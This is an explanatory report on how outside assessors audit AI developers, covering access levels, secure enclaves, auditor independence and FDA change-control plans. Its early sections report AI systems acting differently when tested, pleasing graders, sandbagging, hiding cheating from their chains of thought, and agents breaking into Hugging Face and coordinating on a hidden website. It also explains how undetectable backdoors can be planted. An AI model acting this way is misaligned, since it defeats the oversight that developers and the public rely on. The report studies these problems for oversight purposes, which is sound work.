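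Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and for some models it does. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience, writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. In a related study, described by MINT Research, Apollo compared an earlier and a later version of a model from an OpenAI training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, the later version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for the earlier version. This was one scenario and an unusual training run, but it suggests that training can teach a model to please its grader.

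Assessors with white-box access can partly address the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that its researchers suppressed internal signals linked to the model's awareness of being tested, and that in some cases the model then misbehaved more. An outside assessor who could only send the model prompts could not have run this experiment.

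A model may also hold back for reasons unrelated to tests. Suppose a model did worse on safety research than on comparable work with another purpose, without disclosing it. An assessor with only black-box access could discover the gap by giving the model matched tasks that differed in their stated purpose, but it would first have to suspect that the purpose mattered. The developer's staff could watch the model at work and might see it abandon solutions that were working.

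### Flaws that no assessor can find

Full access has limits too. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, for some models, an assessor with full access may still be unable to detect a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets someone who knows a secret change a model's output by slightly altering the input. For example, a dishonest contractor could train a loan-scoring model for a bank, then sell rejected applicants small changes to their applications that turn a refusal into an approval.

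The paper proves two results:

1. Anyone who trains a classifier can add a backdoor that black-box testing will not find. The backdoor opens only for inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key. An assessor with limited computing power could query the clean model and the altered one side by side and would still have practically no chance of finding an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does.
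2. For certain simple kinds of network, the backdoor also withstands white-box inspection. An assessor with all the weights and the training data can't tell the altered model from a clean one. The proofs cover models trained with a technique called random Fourier features and some networks with a single hidden layer and random weights. They assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

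The second result does not cover large language models, whose weights come from long training, so nobody has proved that white-box inspection of them must fail. Both results also concern deliberate sabotage. No secret key protects an accidental fault, which is usually much easier to trigger.

In the second result, the saboteur hides the backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from. Inspecting the finished model can't reveal this, but an assessor who had controlled the source of those numbers and verified the training could have prevented it. If someone might have sabotaged a product, access to the training process can therefore be more useful than access to the weights.

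### Following the training run

Apollo Research reaches a similar conclusion about misbehaviour that nobody planted. According to MINT Research, it expects signs of scheming, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions, to appear partway through training and then to disappear from view before the final version. Assessors have usually tested only that final version. Apollo proposes three levels of access to the training run:

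- Intermediate versions of the model, so that assessors can see when a behaviour began.
- The training data, the tasks, the scoring rules and records of what the model did.
- A record of the developer's own decisions, including what it changed after each warning sign.

An assessor would have to see all of a developer's training corrections together, because each would look reasonable in the documentation. For example, if a model's chain of thought mentions cheating, the developer may train it on examples with cleaner reasoning. This may be a sensible correction, but after enough of them the model may have learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

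OpenAI's most serious incident shows what an assessor misses without these records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI analysed that itself and reported that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it. This finding mattered most for preventing a repeat, but the investigators had no mandate to check it.

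Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught this problem. It wants assessors to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it gains if developers accept the argument. But some developers' records support the argument. MINT Research reports that Anthropic screened the training tasks for its Claude Mythos Preview model in advance and admitted that the screening had not caught every problematic task in time. An assessor who tested only the finished model would not have known which tasks to worry about.

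### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), meant to show readers how far to trust an audit. They published the scale in January 2026 and gave readiness dates for the top two levels on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Expected readiness | Can it rule out deception by the company? |
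|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, limited attempts to provoke failures, interviews with key staff | Already in use | No. Auditors mostly take the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety arguments, incident records, samples of logs and training data; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, looking for sandbagging, comparing the audited model with the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 | No. It can expose negligence and selective reporting |
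| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; the right to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, accounting for the use of computing power | Possibly early 2027 | It can expose most concealment, but not the most sophisticated |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to data centres | Several independent teams, tests of the hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 | Yes, except for wholly new methods of evasion |

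By very uncertain estimates, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and audits at the top levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies that spend far more on training a single model. The shortage of skilled auditors and companies' reluctance to admit them are probably bigger obstacles than cost.

Higher levels are meant to prevent the false conclusions that come from assessing one model in isolation. An AAL-1 audit of a well-guarded public chatbot could be accurate and still leave out a more capable internal model with access to many of the company's systems. Auditors at the top levels also track computing power, because a large unexplained amount may mean that the company has trained a model it hasn't mentioned.

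By December 2026, assessors had gone beyond AAL-1 but had not completed a full AAL-2 audit in any of the best-known cases. For the month-long assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

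METR's access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data affected what it could conclude in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had much less basis for disputing Anthropic's view of the threshold.

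Even with access to confidential evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, did not settle how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very unsure about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't interpret it themselves.

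In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they may see intermediate models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers. Six Apollo employees will spend four months at OpenAI. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

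These projects have much of the access that the table requires for AAL-2, but each is too short or too narrow to qualify. None resembles AAL-3, under which auditors could examine anything for years and someone other than the company would pay them. An assessor can therefore find carelessness at a leading AI company today, but can't rule out deception by the company.

### Looking without leaking

Several techniques reduce the risk that an assessor will leak the weights or other secrets, at very different costs.

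The simplest way to give an assessor access to confidential material is a secure reading room, where assessors work on the developer's premises and computers and take nothing away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors examine nuclear sites in person. The main costs are travel, supervision and staff time. Outsiders get no technical proof of what happened in the room and must rely on the assessor and its contract. The developer may also be able to see which tests the assessor runs on its machines. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than assessors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

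Assessors can also work remotely by sending programs that run on the model's weights inside the company's servers and return only the results. This requires careful design, because some results could let a recipient reconstruct the weights. One proposal is to give the assessor a mock model for developing tests, which the company then runs on the real model.

Secure enclaves protect both sides. An enclave is a protected area of a computer's processor and memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the code running inside. In August 2026, Google used this technique to let two outside bodies test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could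 not see the questions. The main steps were:

1. Google and the evaluator each submitted code and approved the other's. They could hide confidential parts, provided that these used only operations with no route to the network.
2. The hardware attested that the approved code was running.
3. The encrypted weights and test questions entered the enclave, and the model answered the questions there.
4. The evaluator alone decrypted the answers and graded them.

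An earlier trial in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The 2026 pilot was the first with secrets that the parties wanted to protect. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software for both.

MINT Research reports that running the enclave adds under 5% to the computing, and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Some of Google's proprietary code remained outside the planned checks, which the evaluator accepted. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluator still had to trust Google to some extent. The model also fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many.

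An enclave proves that agreed code ran and that neither side read the other's secrets, but it doesn't make the test more thorough. The evaluators in Google's pilot sent questions and graded answers, so they had black-box access with better privacy. In principle, an enclave could also run white-box tests, but the developer would have to approve code that examined its weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Kroll and colleagues proposed for lotteries, rely on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which the developer publishes a commitment to a model and can then prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular answer came from that model. Anyone can check the proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*,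 gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times, which is far too high for proving every answer to every customer.

### Is it the model that customers use?

An audit is no use to customers if the company then serves them a different model. This can happen without dishonesty, since developers often update models and some route easy questions to cheaper ones. An inspector at the company's servers could check the signature of the weights, as casino inspectors do with slot machines, but customers can't, because they see only the answers.

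The AAL-2 method is statistical. The auditor records how the audited model tends to answer many questions and compares this with how the public service answers them. The method is cheap and needs no special hardware, but it can miss small changes. A company that recognised the auditor's questions could also send them to the audited model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) proposes using enclaves for both the audit and the public service. The hardware would attest that the model answering a customer is the one that passed the audit. This is stronger evidence, but the company must run its service in enclaves.

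Proofs such as FlashProve's could work as spot checks. If a company committed to its model beforehand and a regulator then picked answers at random, the company would have to prove only those answers. Proving one answer in 1,000 would increase the total computation by less than a tenth. If the company had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it, by the same 3/*n* rule. The regulator would have to choose the answers after the company had given them, and treat a missing proof as a failure.

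A model can behave differently even when its weights stay the same, because the company can change the instructions that precede each conversation, relax a filter or connect the model to new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can matter a great deal. A certificate would therefore have to list the settings the assessor examined, and the commitment or attestation would have to cover them too.

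### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Experiments could partly resolve the dispute about access. Researchers could plant different faults in copies of a model and give each copy to several teams. Some teams could only query the model, some would also have the weights, and some would have the weights and the training records. The researchers would count how many faults each team found and how many false alarms it raised. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* is a small version of this experiment for a single kind of fault. The experiment would have to include the largest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

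Real assessments could also provide evidence of how much access an assessor needs. If every report stated which findings the assessor could have made with queries alone, and which needed weights, training data or interviews, a few dozen reports would show what the deeper access added. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer, which would make such comparisons easier. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The comparison would therefore need teams of similar ability, since a skilled team with no internal files could easily find more than an unskilled team with all of them.

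The answer would matter for the EU's rules, which give a notified body access to a model's weights only after other means have proved insufficient. If assessors with the weights regularly found serious faults in models that had passed every other test, that order would be wrong. If they seldom did, and most of the extra findings came from training records, lawmakers could leave the weights with the developer and require the records instead.

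## Whether an assessor paid by the developer reports what it finds

An assessor can have all the access it needs and still leave a fault out of its report. In Europe, developers choose and pay their notified bodies. Slot machine makers pay the laboratories that test for Nevada, and AI companies decide which evaluators get access. An assessor that hopes for more work from the same client has a reason to be lenient. There is little evidence from AI on how often assessors are lenient, and the best evidence comes from factories in India.

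### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these auditors told the truth and whether different incentives would make them more honest.

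The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and both groups said that a factory could buy a report for $200 to $300, well below the cost of taking the measurements. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

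The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one group, 240 factories kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things over two years:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, nearly twice what the other factories reported paying and enough to cover the measurements.
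3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some of the factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

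| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for soot and dust that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for soot and dust that the repeat checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported most soot and dust readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, though the true figure was seldom in that range. They apparently made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths.

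Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at factories in the reformed group. This suggests that the difference came from the incentives rather than from the reform attracting auditors with more skill or better character.

Factories under the reformed system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and the estimate drops to 0.11 if the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it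 had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. Honest reports would probably have changed much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests this payment helped. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after someone rechecked one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised.

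The experiment is strong evidence that who chooses, pays and checks an assessor can change what it reports. It doesn't measure how often AI evaluators mislead. Gujarat's auditors worked in a market where audits were cheap and some auditors apparently sold reports without measuring anything, while the best-known AI evaluators depend on their reputation for careful research. Another engineer could also repeat the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. A supervisor could similarly repeat an evaluator's test of an AI model, but not the evaluator's judgement that a company's safety culture is good enough.

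### A notified body that missed a fraud

About 300,000 women received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and its design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone. For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that it mixed itself. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff removed the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. In 2013, a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

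PIP deceived its notified body, so the case does not show a paid assessor finding a fault and keeping quiet. But payment may still have mattered, because competition for clients can weaken an audit without anyone writing a false report. Announced visits that focus on paperwork are cheap and convenient for the client, and a notified body that insisted on more could lose customers to a rival.

In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant to test how far a company could shop around for approval. The implant was modelled on a type that had harmed patients, and they found a notified body that was prepared to approve it. A company needs only one such body, because its certificate is valid throughout the EU.

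A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim that year but accepted in a later case that patients could in principle sue a notified body. French courts contradicted one another until the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

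EU legislators changed the rules before the courts decided who was to blame. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits, largely because of the PIP breast implant scandal.

### When the manufacturer's own staff certify

By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees acting for the FAA were certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts, according to figures that Brundage and colleagues cite. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

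Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about this change. (A jury later acquitted one of the two.)

The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were supposed to put the agency's interests before the company's. In internal surveys, 39% of them perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues add that managers often overruled technical experts who raised concerns. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

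Boeing paid these employees and decided on their promotions, so their work was closer to first-party assessment than to an outside audit. A hired laboratory has other clients and can stay in business if it loses one. The 737 MAX is therefore good evidence against letting AI companies certify themselves under a regulator's name, but weaker evidence against independent assessors whom the companies pay. It also shows that the regulator needs its own experts, because an official who doesn't understand a design can't tell whether the manufacturer's staff have left something out.

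### Private review in Europe and public review in the United States

Medical devices allow a rough comparison between assessors whom developers choose and a public agency that they can't avoid. In *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (*BMJ*, 2016), Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that entered the European market between 2005 and 2010.

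Safety alerts or recalls later affected 62 (27%) of the 232 devices that Europe had approved first and 11 (14%) of the 77 that the United States had approved first. After adjusting for differences between the devices, the researchers estimated that the European-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

This result fits the suspicion that private assessors are more lenient, but it has several other possible explanations:

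- European law at the time asked whether a device was safe and worked as the developer claimed, while US law generally asked for more evidence that high-risk devices helped patients. A strict assessor would still have passed more devices under the European rules.
- Companies may have taken their more novel and riskier designs to Europe first because approval there was quicker.
- Faults tend to appear where a product first goes on sale. A company could correct a device after trouble in Europe, or never apply in the United States. At least 103 of the European-first devices had no US approval.
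- Alerts and recalls measure the faults that someone noticed and acted on, which may differ from the harm to patients.

Developers also pay the FDA, through fees that Congress authorises. But they can't take a rejected application to a competing agency, and the reviewer's income does not depend on whether the developer comes back. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of different rules from the effect of different kinds of assessor.

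Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of companies rated by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Who pays AI evaluators and who lets them in

Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators rely on both philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Some refuse payment for certain work. For example, METR and its partner Redwood Research took no money from OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

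Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to see anything confidential. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would lose them access to the next model. They don't document a case of this, and METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's view of its own risk threshold without losing access, though a less established evaluator might find it harder to criticize a developer publicly.

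A company can also influence the result through the scope it agrees with the assessor, as the Hugging Face investigation shows. METR's agreement with OpenAI limited the work to how the agents had behaved, reasoned and cooperated. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the break-in had done, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's report. METR also stated there that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

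Citing the *New York Times*, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive in September that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to coordinate for weeks. Blumenthal is promoting a bill that would make independent audits compulsory, and in the letter he asks whether OpenAI refused any requests for information but does not prove that it did. Still, an investigation that concentrated on one week was unlikely to establish how long such behaviour had gone on.

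So METR seems to have reported what it found and been open about the limits. The auditors in Gujarat invented readings, but an AI company doesn't need its evaluator to do that if it can choose which questions the evaluator answers.

Companies can then use an assessor's answers to resist other requests. When Representative Greg Casar's office wrote to ask OpenAI about its models' security incidents and request the logs, the company pointed to METR and Redwood's assessment, among other documents. A second letter called this insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs.

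The White House accord of September 2026 does little to prevent any of this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does leave these gaps. Accounting has already shown the danger. According to Brundage and colleagues, the auditor Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from consulting for it, so it risked auditing work it had helped to design.

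### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

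OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

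The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told orally that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR had been part of the job. According to Wang, OpenAI objected that Wang had opened an executive's email, but the company had granted that access for recruiting and had not acted on Wang's request to remove it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking information to the press and any improper contact with METR. They also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

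Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers know only what it told them. Confidential assessment would be impossible if a company couldn't punish real breaches of confidentiality. OpenAI also continued to work with outside assessors, signing new agreements with METR and three others the following month. But if other employees believe that a colleague lost a job for talking to an evaluator, even if it isn't true, they may volunteer less in interviews, and the evaluator may never notice. Boeing's certifying staff had similar fears.

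### Which remedies the evidence supports

**Assigning the assessor** has the best support, because it was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. When companies can't choose their assessors, assessors can't win business by being lenient. This is harder to arrange in AI because there are few specialists. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms took part in each year of the experiment, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in testing the most advanced AI for safety. A random draw among a handful of organisations could send a specialist in biological weapons to examine deceptive behaviour. A public body could instead choose a suitable team, or the company could name several and let that body decide. Requiring companies to change assessors periodically is a weaker substitute, since Gujarat's three-year limit had not kept its auditors honest.

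Pooling the fees would end direct payment from the developer to the assessor. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources including insurers, an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They recommend none of them yet, because there is so little evidence beyond the Gujarat study. Insurers have a strong interest in accurate assessments of the risks they cover, but less interest in harms their policies exclude. The fee also has to be large enough to pay for a proper assessment. A fund would not give an assessor access, as METR's unpaid investigation shows, so the law would have to specify that access and let the assessor set the scope. METR already proposes something similar for serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead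 or review the investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

**An auditor of auditors** would do for AI what the repeat checks did in Gujarat, provided that it repeated tests as well as reading reports. Supervision doesn't guarantee good audits, though. Brundage and colleagues note that the US body that inspects the auditors of public companies has repeatedly found box-ticking and poor attention to detail. Rechecking a sample is also less likely to reach a dishonest auditor when there are few audits, as there are in AI. If a supervisor rechecks a fifth of all readings, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. If it instead repeats a fifth of all audits, an evaluator who misreports two has only a 36% chance of having at least one repeated. The supervisor would therefore do better to repeat a few tests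 from every audit.

Liability gives an assessor a reason to be careful, but PIP's patients waited more than a decade for the Paris ruling. Small evaluators couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe, and the threat of ruin might drive them out of the field or make them fill their reports with disclaimers. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. Careless or dishonest auditors would still be liable, but courts could apply this standard only once the profession had agreed what best practice is. Liability seems more useful as a backstop than as the main safeguard.

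**Published reports** let outsiders notice what an assessor did not examine. Because METR published its scope, critics could compare its week in July with the weeks of posts on the German website. But publication alone wouldn't have exposed Gujarat's auditors. Readers might have wondered why so many readings were just below the limit, but they would have needed independent measurements to know that the figures were false.

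### How much disclosure an honest assessor needs

None of the four changes in Gujarat involved publishing anything. A second assessor, also working confidentially, was enough to make the first one more honest. This is the best evidence that confidential assessment can work, as long as somebody independent checks it.

But the old system had continued even though the regulator, the auditors and the factories, who all had confidential access, knew its reports were unreliable. The factories even asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't follow up on them. A supervisor that works in secret can neglect its duties just as an auditor can, and so can another secret supervisor placed above it.

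The public therefore needs to know, even if it never sees the product's files, at least who chose and paid the assessor, who set the scope of the assessment, what the company refused to show, and how often repeat checks confirmed the assessor's findings. Supervisors could also publish how many applications each assessor rejects and how many of its certified products later cause problems. An assessor with difficult clients might look bad on these figures, so readers would also need to know what kinds of product it examines.

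### Testing the assessors

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment on people who assess AI systems. They could pay these assessors to review realistic company files with known problems, such as an incident missing from a log or a failed test that the summary leaves out. Half the assessors would know that the company decides whether to hire them again, and the other half would know that a public body decides. The researchers would count how many of the problems each group reported.

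If independent assessors reported 90% of the problems and dependent ones 70%, the experiment would need about 60 reviews in each group, with one planted problem per review, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the same team did several reviews. That is a lot for such a small field, but general audit firms and notified bodies could also take part. Assessors may also report more honestly in an experiment than they would with a client whose business is worth millions.

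Regulators could collect more realistic evidence from medical devices by having a second body assess a random sample of the products that notified bodies have certified, without knowing the first verdict. The developer could have no part in choosing the second body and could not hire it later. If the second assessments showed that notified bodies missed serious problems more often when they got a larger share of their income from the developer, legislators would have good reason to stop developers from choosing their own assessors, for AI as well as for medical devices.

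## Whether a regulator can approve changes in advance

A certificate applies to the version that the assessor examined, and developers of AI products may replace that version within weeks. If every change required a new assessment, developers would wait for months or stop improving their products, but without any reassessment the certificate would soon describe a product that nobody uses. US medical device law offers a compromise, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the developer can then make the listed changes without a new application.

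### What a plan contains

The FDA authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress later gave them a legal basis in section 515C of the device statute. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, said in an agency webinar that the section covers every type of device and that plans are optional. A developer without a plan must file a new submission for each significant change.

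The current guidance for AI products is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency first finalised in December 2024 and reissued the following August. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states how often the developer expects to make changes, whether software will install them automatically, and whether all customers will get the same version.
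2. The modification protocol explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks that the developer sets in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the method in the plan once, and the developer then applies it to each update and assesses the results itself. The developer keeps the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, and nobody at the agency reads it before the update is released. In ISO/IEC's terms, each update gets only a first-party assessment, even though the plan got a third-party one.

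Inspectors can read the records later, but most 510(k) devices reach the market without an inspection. The FDA must refuse a plan for a high-risk device if it finds that the company's production controls break the rules. For a 510(k) device, it can refuse one only in certain cases where the failings could seriously endanger health. So patients may depend on a company's own testing of updates before any inspector has seen how the company works.

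### Which changes qualify

A planned change must keep the device within its intended purpose, and the developer must be able to test the change. The guidance gives three suitable kinds of change: better performance from retraining on the same type of data, new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, and better results for a particular group of the patients the device already serves. The FDA illustrates the limits with invented products, including these four.

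| Product | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity; more types of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on phones whose cameras meet listed specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera; a version for patients |
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity | Predicting instability before it begins |
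| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for patients with a particular condition | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |

The change to the ventilator software was in the plan. It falls outside the advance approval only because the developer couldn't determine the right answers by the method it had specified, and the FDA would want to review the new method.

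If an update misses its pass mark, the developer must record the failure and not release the update. The developer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is sensible when, say, someone loaded damaged files, but it also lets the developer decide which failures count. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

### What users and the public learn

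The FDA recommends that developers tell users in the labelling that the device has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the developer should describe what changed, what data it used and how well the device now works. Public summaries should describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each update must reach, apart from trade secrets. The full plan stays in the confidential file.

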